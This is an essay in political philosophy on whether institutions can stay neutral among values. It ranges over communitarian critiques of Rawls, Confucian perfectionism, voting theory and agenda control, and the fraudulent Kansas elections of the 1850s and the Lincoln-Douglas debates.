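Sandel thought that Americans had come to live by this theory. *The Constitution of the Procedural Republic* (Sandel, 1997) describes a public life in which government stays neutral among moral and religious outlooks and protects a framework of rights, and contrasts it with an older republican tradition. *The Politics of Public Identity* (Sandel, 2000) explains that for republicans, freedom means sharing in self-government, which requires citizens who know about public affairs and care about the common good. A republican state therefore cannot be indifferent to its citizens' character.

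Sandel's clearest example is a pair of Supreme Court cases. In 1940 the Court upheld the expulsion of two children of Jehovah's Witnesses who had refused to salute the flag at school. Justice Felix Frankfurter held that a state may use the salute to foster the "cohesive sentiment" on which liberty depends. Three years later the Court reversed itself, and Justice Robert Jackson wrote that no official may prescribe what is orthodox in politics, nationalism or religion. Sandel sees this as a move from one idea of freedom to another, and thinks Americans lost something by it in the long run.

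The example gives Sandel only limited support. The Witnesses were about as encumbered as people can be, since they believed that God forbade the salute, yet the neutral ruling protected them after the republican one had upheld their children's expulsion. Sandel has a better case against the reasons judges later gave for such protection. In 1985 Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that the religious beliefs which deserve respect are those that come from "free and voluntary choice", but many believers think they had no choice. A court that protects religion because people choose it may have trouble explaining why a believer's duty deserves more protection than other things people choose, such as hobbies.

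Economic policy has a less obvious effect on citizens' characters. Louis Brandeis, a reformer who later joined the Supreme Court, wanted to break up monopolies because he thought independent shopkeepers made better citizens than chain-store clerks did. He favoured letting Gillette fix the retail price of its razors so that chains could not undercut the local druggist. Thurman Arnold, who took over federal antitrust enforcement in 1938, brought more cases than all his predecessors combined, but he did it to lower the price of "pork chops, bread, spectacles, drugs, and plumbing". A country of chain stores also shapes its citizens' characters, as Brandeis had warned, so Arnold's approach was less neutral than it sounds, even though he took people's preferences as given rather than trying to improve them.

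Sandel concludes that the procedural republic cannot sustain the liberty it promises, because it does not produce citizens who can govern themselves. If true, this would be a serious objection to the values as well as to the claim of neutrality. His evidence is that Americans felt increasingly powerless over the same decades in which neutrality spread. But the economy also became national and then global in those decades, as he says, and his history gives no way to separate the two causes.

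### Liberalism as one tradition among others

The writers whom critics usually group with Sandel as communitarians had different complaints. Bell (2005), in *A Communitarian Critique of Liberalism*, notes that none of them adopted the label and that Alasdair MacIntyre flatly rejected it.

Charles Taylor argued in his essay *The Politics of Recognition* that liberalism is the political expression of some cultures and cannot be a meeting ground for all of them. He observed that the separation of religion from politics grew out of Western Christianity and that many Muslims do not accept it, though liberals present it as a way for people of every faith to live together. His other main example was Quebec, which restricted the use of English in schools and on shop signs so that French would survive. A neutral liberal government can make French available to anyone who wants it, but Quebec also wanted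 to ensure that there would still be French speakers several generations later, and it adopted policies to produce them.

Taylor did not conclude that liberal values are mistaken. He thought a society could pursue a goal like Quebec's so long as it protected fundamental rights, and during the affair over Salman Rushdie's *The Satanic Verses* he did not suggest that liberals should compromise on murder. Values that originated in one part of the world may still be right everywhere. But if Taylor is right, liberals can no longer claim to offer neutral ground. That claim was supposed to answer the complaint about authority, and a Muslim who is told to keep his religion out of politics for the sake of neutrality has reason to find the answer unconvincing.

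In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), MacIntyre used the history of liberal philosophy to argue that liberalism had itself become a tradition. Liberals had set out to find principles that any rational person would accept, whatever their tradition, but two centuries later they still disagreed about what those principles were. Meanwhile, liberalism had acquired classic texts, a settled set of disputes and institutions for continuing them, as traditions do. It had also acquired a good of its own, the continuation of the liberal order.

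Two centuries of failure to find neutral principles is some evidence that there are none, but not proof. Being a tradition also doesn't count against liberalism in particular, since on MacIntyre's account everyone reasons from within one. He thought people could still compare traditions by asking which one solves its own problems and explains its rivals' failures, and that the tradition of Aristotle and Aquinas did better. His case that liberal values are wrong rests on that comparison. MacIntyre admired close local communities whose members accept the roles they are given, but Bell thinks this kind of society is ill-suited to large industrial countries.

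Michael Walzer argued in *Spheres of Justice* (1983), from which Farrelly reprints an extract, that no list of primary goods could cover every society and still be useful. Bread, for example, is food, but it is also the body of Christ and a means of hospitality, and if the gods require people to burn it, its use as food may not come first. Walzer held that the meaning of a good determines who should have it. Medieval Christians condemned the sale of church offices because they understood an office as something for the learned and pious. He also doubted that people who chose principles behind a veil of ignorance would recognise the choice as their own once they regained their memories. He thought they would be more likely to ask what people who share their culture should choose.

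Walzer's argument goes further than Taylor's or MacIntyre's. If justice depends on shared meanings, then liberal principles are unjust in a society whose members understand their goods differently. Walzer accepted this, and gave the Indian caste system as an example of a society that may be just by its own standards. Bell remarks that few readers found the example inspiring, partly because many Indian thinkers want to be rid of caste. It is also hard to say whose meanings count as shared. A Brahmin and a sweeper may describe the same arrangement very differently, and the sweeper may have had little chance to record his description. Walzer's theory is also awkward for anyone who wants to steer the distant future, because he held that meanings change over time, and a founder cannot consult people who do not yet exist about the meanings they will share.

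### Political, not metaphysical

Rawls had invited some of this criticism by writing in 1971 that the original position lets us see our place in society from the standpoint of eternity. Philip Pettit objected in 1974 that a theorist cannot use it to escape his own place and time. From 1985 Rawls presented his theory as "political not metaphysical". He no longer needed a particular account of the self, since his aim was to find terms on which people who disagree about such things could live together.

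He expected the disagreement to last because of what he called the burdens of judgment. Mang lists six of them in *Perfectionism, Political Justification, and Confucianism*. For example, the evidence on moral questions is complex and conflicting, and people who agree on which evidence is relevant may still weigh it differently because they have lived different lives. Two careful and honest people can therefore reach opposite conclusions about religion without either being at fault.

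Rawls's solution was an overlapping consensus. As Peddle (1997) explains in *Liberalism, Republicanism And The Spirit Of American Politics*, citizens with conflicting doctrines support the same political principles without relying on any single doctrine as the foundation. A Catholic might support religious liberty because God wants faith to be free, and a follower of John Stuart Mill because people develop by choosing for themselves. Rawls meant this to be more stable than a truce. Two equally strong churches may tolerate each other only until one grows, whereas people who support toleration from within their own beliefs have no reason to abandon it when they gain power. The consensus comes with a duty of public reason, under which citizens should argue about constitutional essentials from premises others could accept, not from scripture.

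This is a fair answer to the charge about the self, and it concedes a lot to Taylor and MacIntyre. Bell reports that Rawls now offered the best account of liberal democratic culture, for communities whose members are willing to look for consensus. In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls added that liberal societies must tolerate some undemocratic ones, provided they secure basic human rights, consult their members and leave their neighbours alone.

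The drawback is that the theory depends on a culture that already exists. Rawls could assume that his readers thought of citizens as free and equal. Someone designing institutions to last a thousand years cannot assume that people will still think so at the end of that time, and if he tries to ensure that they do, he is shaping their values. Kymlicka similarly criticizes liberals in general for tending to treat a tolerant and diverse culture as self-sustaining, when it is a historical achievement that people can lose.

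### Is it reasonable to set a true belief aside?

Sandel was not satisfied with the new version. Peddle quotes his claim that even a purely political theory of justice sometimes has to take a position on the question "it purports to bracket". Sandel argues that setting a moral view aside for the sake of agreement is reasonable only if the view is false, because if it is true, the state has agreed to ignore something that matters.

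This is too strong as a general rule, because a person can be sure of a belief and also sure that the state should not enforce it. Suppose the smaller faith in the town is true. The council may still have good reason not to act on it, and members of that faith may agree, perhaps because they think forced worship is worthless or because they do not trust the next council to pick the same religion. Locke thought that being right gave a church no power over another.

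The argument is much stronger when the belief is about who has rights. In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022, three justices defended a right to abortion partly on the ground that reasonable people disagree and that everyone may define "one's own concept of existence". Opponents who believe that a fetus is a person with a right to life could not accept this as neutral, because in their view it left a class of persons without protection. Those who believe that a fetus is not a person can likewise object that a ban forces women to bear children for the sake of someone else's doctrine.

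There is also more than one way to set such a question aside. In a discussion of the American debates over slavery before the Civil War, Peddle distinguishes leaving a moral question to each territory from leaving it to each individual. Applied to abortion, the two approaches give opposite laws in some states, because the first lets the legislature forbid abortion and the second lets each woman decide. A judge who wants to stay out of the moral argument still has to choose between them, and that requires some view about whose decision it is.

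A legislator's uncertainty about a moral question does not make her decision neutral. If she thinks there is a one in ten chance that a fetus is a person, she has to weigh that chance of permitting grave wrongs by allowing abortion against a nine in ten chance of coercing women for nothing by banning it. She may well decide to leave the choice to the woman, but she will have decided by judging the stakes, including what would follow if a fetus were a person.

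Sandel's rule therefore needs amending to say that setting a moral view aside is reasonable when the reasons for doing so outweigh what would be lost if the view were true. Toleration of religious worship usually passes this test, because a true church loses comparatively little by having to rely on persuasion. Applying the test requires a moral judgment, as Sandel argues, but the test often favours the liberal answer, so it gives no general reason to think that answer wrong. Even a founder who leaves everything to an elected assembly has to make such a judgment before the assembly first meets, because he must decide who may vote.

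### A Confucian alternative

Public reason, as Rawls understood it, keeps judgments about the good life out of the argument over constitutional essentials. Confucian thinkers have asked why it should. They start from a person who is someone's child and perhaps someone's parent, with the duties those positions bring. Bell gives the example of care for the elderly. People in East Asia widely believe that children have a profound duty to look after their parents, and governments there act on this belief. When Bell wrote, mainland China, Japan and Singapore required children to support elderly parents financially, while South Korea and Hong Kong relied on tax breaks and housing benefits.

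A neutral state could pass the same laws to save public money. To a Confucian that would be the wrong reason, because it treats a central part of a good life as a way to balance the budget. Sandel makes a similar complaint, but the Confucians have described working institutions, whereas he mostly described a loss. Bell also cites a 2001 survey in which 42% of Asian Americans, but fewer than one in five white Americans, said they helped to care for or support older relatives. This is evidence that the duty still guides people who live under a liberal government, and so can survive without a Confucian state.

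Confucian perfectionists disagree about how much doctrine the state should adopt. Mang contrasts Jiang Qing, who bases his politics on a particular Confucian account of morality, with Joseph Chan, who does not. Chan thinks that a state which promotes a whole doctrine will damage civility, meaning citizens' concern for their common bond even when they disagree. Like Mang, he would let officials rely only on modest judgments, such as that close relationships and courage make a life better. Steven Wall replied that a complete Confucian doctrine could include civility too. Mang answers that citizens would have to agree on the doctrine before they could use it to justify laws to each other, and that citizens of a modern society will not agree on it.

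Chan and Rawls both want citizens to use reasons that others can accept, but they disagree about whether any judgments about the good life qualify. Tahzib objects that people could reasonably reject even Chan's modest examples. He may be right that a hermit could reasonably reject the value of close relationships. But perfectionists point out that people could also reasonably reject views about justice, so the objection favours Rawls less clearly than it first appears to.

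The Confucian argument exposes the values in a liberal procedure and also offers a rival account of what government is for. If people flourish mainly by fulfilling duties they did not choose, then a constitution that puts individual choice first has its priorities wrong. Whether people do flourish that way is a question about human life that the design of a procedure cannot settle. Kymlicka's practical worry also applies here. When the state ranks ways of life, minorities must defend theirs in terms the majority already accepts, and people who are bad at public argument lose. A daughter who has good reasons for refusing to support a cruel father may struggle to express them in terms of the official ideal of family.

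### Defending freedom as good for people

Some liberals also want to bring the good life back into politics. *Alas, the Time Has Come to Throw John Rawls Under the Bus*, a 2025 essay by a liberal in The New Republic, makes this case. It argues that liberal politicians came to see themselves as referees during the calm decades before 2008, when both sides seemed to accept the rules. Referees cannot change the rules, so neutrality favoured the status quo. It also left liberals out of practice at explaining why anyone should want equal rights, so they had little to say when opponents began to attack those rights openly.

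The essay's remedy, taken from Mill, is for liberals to say that people should be free to decide what kind of people to be because this freedom is good for them. On this view, people who form their own characters live better and are more useful to others. The rules might hardly change, but liberals would defend them with a claim about human flourishing.

The historical argument is suggestive at best. The essayist's only evidence that voters would have responded better to Mill is that people who came to support gay marriage talked about their children's happiness and not about state neutrality. The philosophical argument is that neutrality "can never work at all", because a referee must first know who is a player, and people disagree about who counts as a person. This shows only that nobody can be neutral about everything, and Patten never wanted that kind of neutrality. A state that has taken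 a position on who has rights can still treat those people's religions alike.

Mill's defence also favours a particular view of the good life more strongly than Patten's does. Mill wrote that someone who lets the world choose his plan of life needs no faculty other than "the ape-like one of imitation". That is a harsh judgment of a Jehovah's Witness, or of a wowho looks after her mother because her family has always done so. Patten bases neutrality on self-determination, which he defines as being able to live by the conception of the good one actually holds. It does not matter whether a person chose that conception or was born to it, so Patten's state would leave Sandel's encumbered believer alone unless he interfered with others.

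Patten adds that someone who demands neutral treatment for a conception of the good that is hostile to other people's self-determination contradicts himself, since he claims an opportunity he would deny to others. This argument works against someone who appeals to fairness, but not against someone who says only that God has commanded obedience and that the state should obey. He isn't asking for neutral treatment, so liberals can answer him only by arguing that he is wrong.

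Patten's modest basis has a further limit when applied to the distant future. It protects the conceptions of the good that people hold, and future people don't hold any yet. A founder can't design schools around what the pupils already believe, because the schools will help shape those beliefs. Quebec was open about this when it set out to produce French speakers. Kymlicka's emphasis on revisable ends does give the founder some guidance, which is to raise children who can question what they have learned. But the farmers who want their community to last would recognise that as a choice against them.

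## Can a voting rule avoid taking sides?

Neighbours who disagree about schools, festivals or land could put the matter to a vote. A founder who creates an elected assembly has to decide who may vote and how to combine the votes, and either decision can settle who wins. This is true even though voting seems to require no judgement about how people ought to live, since it only counts what they want.

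### Majority rule for two options

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces it to Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda in the 18th century. A voting rule is anonymous if the result stays the same when voters trade ballots. It is neutral, in this field's sense, if swapping the names of two options on every ballot also swaps them in the result.

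Neutrality in this sense resembles Patten's neutrality of treatment, since it applies to the rule itself and not to anyone's motives or to how well the options do. It is a modest requirement, because even a rule that counts only one man's ballot meets it: whichever option he votes for wins. That rule fails anonymity, since the result would change if he traded ballots with someone who voted differently.

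In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that when there are two options, simple majority is the only rule that meets four conditions. The rule must always give a result, which may be a tie. It must be anonymous and neutral. It must also be positively responsive, meaning that if an option is tied or ahead and one voter shifts towards it, that option wins.

The proof starts with anonymity, which means that only the totals matter. Suppose 50 people vote for each option. Swapping the options' names doesn't change the totals, so it can't change the result. But under neutrality, swapping the names would also swap a winner with the loser, so the result must be a tie. If one voter then changes sides, positive responsiveness makes the option he joins the winner, and further votes for it cannot undo this. So whichever option has more votes wins.

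May's theorem is close to what a founder would hope for, because anyone who accepts its four conditions must also accept majority rule. But people can dispute the conditions. John Stuart Mill rejected anonymity because he wanted educated people to have extra votes. The theorem also covers only two options, and somebody usually has to reduce a longer list to two.

### Three options and three winners

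Suppose 100 voters rank three options as follows.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | B | C |
| 35 | C | B | A |
| 25 | B | C | A |

Under plurality rule, the option with the most first choices wins, so A wins with 40. Under a runoff, the top two options, A and C, go to a second vote. B's 25 supporters move to C, which beats A by 60 to 40. A third rule compares the options in pairs, and B wins because it beats A by 60 to 40 and C by 65 to 35. An option like B, which a majority prefers to each of the others, is called a Condorcet winner (Patty and Penn 2015, *Debates Surrounding Social Choice*).

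All three rules are anonymous and neutral, and with only two options each would be the same as majority rule. Yet they elect three different winners from the same ballots. Anyone who saw the ballots before choosing the rule would in effect be choosing the winner.

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could do better. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains, he wanted a procedure for turning people's preferences into a single ordering of the options from better to worse. It had to work for any set of voter rankings. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ordering must rank them the same way. The group's ordering of any two options must depend only on how voters rank those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Finally, no voter may be a dictator, someone whose preferences always become the group's.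 Arrow proved that with three or more options, no procedure meets all these requirements.

Suppose that, among the 100 voters, B's 25 supporters move C above B. C now has 60 first choices and overtakes A under plurality rule, even though no voter has changed how he ranks A against C. Plurality therefore violates independence.

Comparing the options in pairs satisfies independence, but it may not produce an ordering. If C's 35 supporters in the original ballots had ranked A second instead of B, A would beat B by 75 to 25, B would beat C by 65 to 35, and C would beat A by 60 to 40. Each option would lose to another, a pattern called a Condorcet cycle, so there would be no majority favourite to elect.

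The economist Duncan Black showed that cycles cannot arise if the options lie along a line, such as from low taxes to high, and each voter likes options less the further they are from his favourite. The original ballots fit this pattern, with B in the middle. Arrow's proof also assumes that voters only rank the options. A rule that let them score the options could use more information, but someone would then have to decide whether one voter's seven out of ten means the same as another's.

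### Who sets the agenda?

A chairman can exploit a cycle by choosing the order of the votes. With the altered ballots, if the assembly votes on A against B first, A wins and then loses to C. If it starts with B against C, B wins and then loses to A. If it starts with A against C, C wins and then loses to B. The option that enters last always wins, so the chairman can secure any of the three options even though a majority decides every vote.

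Voters who see this coming may vote differently in the first round, which makes the chairman's job harder but does not end his power. If C enters last, voters know that C would beat A in the final but lose to B. A first-round vote for A is therefore in effect a vote for C, and since 65 voters prefer B to C, B wins. A chairman who wants C now needs A to enter last. A first-round vote for B is then in effect a vote for A, and since 60 voters prefer C to A, C wins. In 1976 Richard McKelvey proved more generally that when policies differ along several dimensions, a series of majority votes can usually lead from any policy to any other.

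With the original ballots, changing the order of the votes doesn't affect the result, because B beats both its rivals. But the chairman can make C win by keeping B off the list. Controlling which options are put to a vote is harder to notice than controlling their order, because nobody counts the votes that an absent option would have received.

Supermajority rules openly favour the status quo. If a change needs two-thirds of 100 votes, the rule is anonymous but not neutral, because passing the change takes 67 votes and blocking it takes only 34. The old law stays in force when a change is blocked, so those who like that law get what they want even if they have only prevented a decision.

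A founder who lets later generations amend his constitution only by a supermajority therefore favors whatever he wrote first. People often defend such rules as protection for minorities, but the rules protect whichever minority benefits from the existing law. A supermajority requirement for abolishing slavery would have protected slaveholders, who were a minority.

### Are all voting rules equally partial?

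When there are more than two options, May's and Arrow's theorems still leave a founder to choose a rule, and he cannot defend his choice by saying that it has every property a fair rule should have. Some rules can still be less partial than others. Dictatorship meets every one of Arrow's conditions except the ban on dictators, but that does not make it as fair as a runoff. Arrow's theorem also shows only that a rule can go wrong on some set of ballots, not how often it will or how badly.

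The timing of the choice also matters. Someone who picks plurality after seeing the 100 ballots is choosing A. A founder who picks it for an assembly that will meet in 300 years can't know what the options will be, so his choice can be neutral in aim. He can still predict what kind of option will do well. Plurality helps an option with a large, loyal following and divided opponents, while comparing options in pairs helps compromises that few people love or hate. A founder who thinks compromise is cowardly has a reason to dislike pairwise comparison, but he would have a much stronger complaint if the constitution gave his opponents two votes each.

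### Who may vote?

All of these rules take the list of voters as given. In 1970 the political scientist Robert Dahl observed that the great philosophers of democracy had almost totally neglected the question of who "the people" are. Frederick Whelan named this the boundary problem in 1983. A vote cannot settle who was entitled to take part in it, and a second vote on that question would need its own list of voters.

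Suppose a town of 1,000 people wants to dam a river, and 600 farmers live downstream. The townspeople favour the dam by 550 to 450, and all the farmers oppose it. If only the town votes, the dam goes ahead. If everyone votes, it loses by 1,050 to 550. The town could first vote on whether to include the farmers, but the dam's supporters would keep them out by 550 to 450. If the farmers could also vote on that question, they would get in, so each electorate would vote to keep its own membership.

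Philosophers have proposed principles for deciding who should vote. One would include everyone subject to the laws in question, which would leave out the farmers if they live outside the town's limits. Another would include everyone the decision affects. Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that this second principle is circular, because whom a decision affects depends on what the voters decide. To avoid this, the vote would have to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, and for large questions that could be nearly everyone in the world. It would also have to include people not yet born, who cannot vote under any rule.

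The regress supports only the conclusion that voting alone cannot identify the right electorate. Some philosophers go further and conclude that the problem has no solution, or that democratic theory permits any electorate at all. But people can still argue about who should vote, and some electorates are indefensible on every serious view. For example, a law that subjects people to lifelong forced labour both affects and governs them, so either principle would give them a vote on it.

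### Popular sovereignty in Kansas

The United States tried to settle the question of slavery by vote in the 1850s. The Missouri Compromise of 1820 had banned slavery in the region that became Kansas. When Senator Stephen Douglas of Illinois wanted to organise the region as a territory, southern senators demanded the repeal of the ban. According to KSGenWeb's *Kansas Nebraska Bill*, Douglas took the bill back to his committee to add the repeal without arousing determined opposition. The bill passed the Senate 37 to 14 and the House 113 to 100, and the president signed it on 30 May 1854.

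The *Kansas-Nebraska Act* declared the old ban on slavery in the two territories "inoperative and void". It said Congress meant neither to bring slavery into any territory nor to exclude it, but to leave the people there "perfectly free to form and regulate their domestic institutions in their own way", which supporters called popular sovereignty. If Congress is taken at its word, its aim was neutral. Opponents could reply that the Act opened Kansas to slavery, which the earlier law had prohibited there, so its effect was not neutral when measured against that law.

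Congress had also decided who counted as the people. Section 23 of *An Act to Organize the Territory of Kansas* (Kansas Office of Revisor of Statutes) gave the vote in the first election to free white men over 21 who actually lived in the territory, so enslaved people had no vote on whether they would remain enslaved. The legislature could decide who voted after that, which let whoever won the first legislative election choose the electorate for the next.

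Both sides therefore had good reason to get their supporters into Kansas early. A New England society helped antislavery settlers move there. This angered proslavery groups in western Missouri, who urged people to vote in Kansas whether or not they lived there (Napier 2004). Their votes helped elect a proslavery delegate to Congress in the autumn of 1854.

Kansas Territory elected its first legislature on 30 March 1855. Cutler describes the election in *History of the State of Kansas*, drawing on a congressional committee's report. About 1,000 armed men from Missouri camped near Lawrence the evening before the election and that morning. They had more men than they needed, so they sent several companies to other polling places. At Bloomington, two election judges refused to accept votes from men who would not swear that they were residents. A crowd led by the postmaster of Westport, Missouri,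 broke in with pistols and knives, and the postmaster gave the judges five minutes to resign or die.

A census a few weeks earlier had counted 2,905 eligible voters. The district totals in Cutler's tables add up to about 6,280 votes, of which the committee judged 1,410 legal. The table below covers the whole territory and the six council districts for which he gives complete figures.

| Council district | Eligible voters | Votes cast | Legal votes | Votes cast as share of eligible voters | Legal turnout |
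|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (includes Lawrence) | 466 | 1,183 | 356 | 254% | 76% |
| Second (Bloomington) | 212 | 330 | 25 | 156% | 12% |
| Fourth | 442 | 855 | 225 | 193% | 51% |
| Fifth | 253 | 343 | 100 | 136% | 40% |
| Ninth | 208 | 412 | 80 | 198% | 38% |
| Tenth | 468 | 1,195 | 162 | 255% | 35% |
| Whole territory | 2,905 | about 6,280 | 1,410 | 216% | 49% |

The Missourians did not think they were cheating. Civil War on the Western Border's *The Contested Election of 1855* notes that the two sides were already disputing the eligibility rules before anyone voted. One man the Missourians proposed as a judge held that anyone could vote "if he had been in the Territory but an hour". Others told the committee that northerners had sent people to make Kansas free, so they had a right to come and make it a slave state. A history on KSGenWeb accepts the charge that the New England society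 was importing voters too. That charge has some force against northerners who came only to vote, but not against settlers who stayed, and most of the Missourians went home within a day.

Historians disagree about who would have won an honest election. Blum (1963), in *Kansas-Nebraska Act*, thought that antislavery settlers were apparently in the majority. The Kansas Historical Society has published the opposite view, that the proslavery party could probably have won decisively without any illegal votes, which would make the invasion a mistake as well as a crime. At the time, Stephens, in *Speech of Hon. Alexander H. Stephens, of Georgia*, told Congress that fewer than 800 people had voted for the free-state side and that no witness had sworn to being kept from the polls. His count agrees with Cutler's tables, but Cutler also reports that men drove several residents from the polls at Lawrence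 and that half the eligible voters in the territory cast no legal vote. The low free-state count is therefore poor evidence of what the residents wanted.

Blum reports that the new legislature set the death penalty for helping a fugitive slave and a prison term for maintaining that slavery was not legal in Kansas. Free-state settlers refused to recognise this legislature and adopted their own constitution in December 1855, so Kansas had two rival governments. The fighting between their supporters gave the territory the name "Bleeding Kansas". In an 1856 report reproduced by Kansas Collection Books, a majority of the House committee concluded that each election under the territorial law had been "carried by organized invasion" from Missouri.

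### The Lecompton constitution

In June 1857 the territory elected delegates to write a state constitution. Free-state voters boycotted the election because they did not trust the voter lists, so proslavery delegates controlled the convention at Lecompton. Free-state voters did vote in the legislative election that October, and the governor and his secretary threw out returns that would have defeated the free-state candidates. In a proclamation in House Divided's *Important from Kansas*, the two officials describe more than 1,200 pretended votes from three precincts in a single county. A few days earlier, they had rejected another set from the Oxford precinct.

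The delegates at Lecompton then used their control of the agenda to prevent voters from rejecting the constitution. They let voters choose only between the constitution "with slavery" and the constitution "without slavery". Even the version without slavery let owners keep the slaves they already had in Kansas. Free-state voters stayed at home again on 21 December 1857, and the constitution with slavery won by 6,226 votes to 569, though many of the winning votes were fraudulent. Two weeks later the new free-state legislature held its own referendum, in which voters could reject both versions. This time proslavery voters stayed at home, and 10,226 people voted against the constitution while 162 voted for one version or the other.

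President James Buchanan still asked Congress to admit Kansas under the Lecompton constitution. Douglas broke with his party to oppose him, because the people of Kansas had never had a fair vote on it. Congress finally sent the matter back to Kansas indirectly, by letting voters either accept statehood under the constitution with a grant of federal land or refuse and wait until the territory had more people. On 2 August 1858 they refused by more than six to one. Kansas entered the Union as a free state in 1861.

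The rules of popular sovereignty left out the enslaved people of Kansas, so better enforcement would not have helped them. It could have prevented the fraud, and one could conclude that popular sovereignty worked in the end, since officials threw out the false returns and voters got a chance to say no. But if the free white men of Kansas had chosen slavery in an honest election, popular sovereignty would have given nobody a reason to object.

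### Lincoln and Douglas

Douglas had to defend that consequence in 1858, when Abraham Lincoln challenged him for his Senate seat. Douglas had said he did not care whether people in Kansas voted the slavery clause down or up. He thought each community should decide for itself, as it did on other local matters, and that trying to impose one answer on the whole country would lead to war. His opposition to the proslavery Lecompton constitution had shown that he meant it. He had helped defeat it because the procedure was unfair, though this did considerable harm to his career.

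Lincoln answered that no one who thought slavery wrong could logically say he didn't care how the vote went. He had given the deeper argument at Peoria in 1854. He accepted the principle of self-government, but said that whether it applied to slavery depended on whether a black man is a man. If he is, a white man who governs him without his consent is doing more than governing himself, and "that is despotism".

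Douglas took a position on this question in the first debate, at Ottawa, when he said that white men had made the government for the benefit of white men and their posterity. His neutrality about slavery therefore rested on a view about who counted, and anyone who rejected that view had no reason to accept his neutrality. Sandel later used these debates against Rawls, but they are more damaging to Douglas than to liberals who start from equal rights.

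Lincoln wanted Congress to keep slavery out of the territories, whatever white settlers there wanted. He did not propose to solve the problem by enlarging the electorate, and at Charleston, in the fourth debate, he said he had never favoured letting black people vote or serve on juries. His proposal for Congress openly took a side on slavery, and the Supreme Court had already ruled against it in *Dred Scott* (1857), holding that Congress had no power to exclude slavery from a territory. The ruling also made it doubtful whether settlers could exclude slavery before statehood, because the Kansas-Nebraska Act had left them free "subject only to the Constitution". When Lincoln pressed Douglas on this at Freeport, Douglas replied that slavery could not survive without local laws to protect it, so a territorial legislature could keep it out by declining to pass them.

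Even the election between the two men depended on a voting rule. At the time, state legislatures chose senators, and Douglas won the Illinois legislature's vote 54 to 46, although Republican candidates had received more votes across the state than his Democrats.

### Can a constitution protect only fair process?

More than a century later, American lawyers debated whether judges could police the democratic process without imposing values. Ely (1978) argued in *Toward a Representation-reinforcing Mode of Judicial Review* that they could. He used "value imposition" to mean singling out certain goods as so important that no legislature may restrict them. He wanted judges to leave those choices to elected politicians and to step in only to keep the channels of political change open or to stop a majority from denying a minority the consideration it gives itself.

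Ely argued that the Constitution works mostly in this way. Its original text is largely about who holds which powers and how they get them, and when he wrote, five of the eleven amendments since 1913 had extended the right to vote. Attempts to write particular values into it had usually ended in repeal. He admitted some exceptions, of which slavery was the largest. The framers protected slavery from ordinary politics, and the Thirteenth Amendment later forbade it because it was morally intolerable. Ely thought it forced to call the amendment a procedural reform on the ground that slaves cannot take part in politics. He wrote that the Constitution had never been neutral on slavery.

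Ely had listed Laurence Tribe, another constitutional lawyer at Harvard, among those who assumed that judges filling gaps in the Constitution must impose values. Tribe replied in *The Puzzling Persistence of Process-Based Constitutional Theories* (1980) that many of the Constitution's main commitments, including those on religion, property and slavery, are plainly substantive. Even its procedural rules, he argued, depend on a view of what people are owed, because nobody can decide who should vote or why a person deserves a hearing without one. Ely's protection for minorities has the same problem. Laws burden pickpockets as well as Catholics, and a judge who protects only the Catholics must think that picking pockets is wrong and being a Catholic is not.

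Tribe's argument succeeds against a theory that claims to contain no values, but Ely was more careful than that. In a footnote he allowed that people may value fair procedures for their own sake and may call this a value if they like. He would then say that it is the value that judges should enforce, because it supports representative democracy and because judges, as outsiders to politics, are well placed to protect it. This position resembles Patten's downstream neutrality. The remaining dispute is over how many other values judges need to apply the value of fair procedure, and the example of the pickpockets suggests that they need more than Ely hoped.

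Still, Ely's method did stop him from writing his own opinions into law. In *John Hart Ely would disown Comparative Political Process Theory*, Tiojanco (2024) recounts that Ely agreed with the moral and political conclusion of *Roe v. Wade*, which established a right to abortion in 1973, but called it "a very bad decision" because he could find no basis for it in the Constitution. Yet in 1992 he wrote to the justices who had upheld *Roe* that overturning it would have been a terrible mistake. When the Court overturned it in 2022, it quoted Ely and used his approach. Tiojanco also notes that people in the Philippines and Malaysia regard wide participation in policymaking between elections as a defining part of democracy. A judge who protects "the democratic process" in those countries has to know which idea of democracy he is protecting.

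Ely's most useful suggestion for people outside the electorate is to tie their interests to those of people inside it. In *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), the Supreme Court struck down a Maryland tax that fell only on banks the state had not chartered. The Court would have allowed Maryland to tax the national bank's land at the rate all landowners in the state paid, because those landowners could vote out a legislature that taxed land too heavily. Their votes would also protect the bank, which could not vote.

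This protection fails when voters can gain from what outsiders lose. British politicians told the American colonists that Parliament represented them even though they elected none of its members, just as it represented Manchester, which also elected none. Daniel Dulany of Maryland answered that a tax on Manchester would also hurt the British voters who lived among its people, whereas a tax on America might hurt no voter in Britain and could even lower British taxes. People not yet born are in the colonists' position. Today's voters can borrow money, spend it on themselves and leave them the debt, even if the assembly treats all living voters alike.

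## Does fair deliberation favour some speakers or conclusions?

A vote records what people want when they reach the ballot box. Deliberative democrats think voters should first have to defend their preferences to people who disagree. The 550 townspeople who favour damming the river could win a vote without meeting any of the 600 farmers downstream. If the townspeople had to explain to the farmers why the town should take their water, some might change their minds, and others might settle for a smaller dam.

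### Habermas and Cohen on ideal deliberation

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas gave this idea its most influential form. As a review essay in Boston Review explains, he holds that a rule is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in rational discourse. They must be able to accept freely how everyone's following the rule would affect each person's interests. In rational discourse, anyone may take part, make or question any claim, and voice any need, and nobody may use force or threats to prevent this. Participants should yield only to the better argument.

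A philosopher could apply this test alone, as with Rawls's original position, but Habermas insists on actual discussion because he thinks nobody can reliably work out alone what other people could accept. For example, the townspeople may know how much water the dam would hold back without knowing that the farmers baptise their children in the river. If most people agree on a law after an adequate discussion, Habermas treats this as evidence that everyone would agree under ideal conditions. He thinks the state may then enforce the law, even though the majority may be wrong. Lafont's *Is the Ideal of a Deliberative Democracy Coherent?* describes a further reason for actual discussion, which is that people should make their own laws as well as benefit from them.

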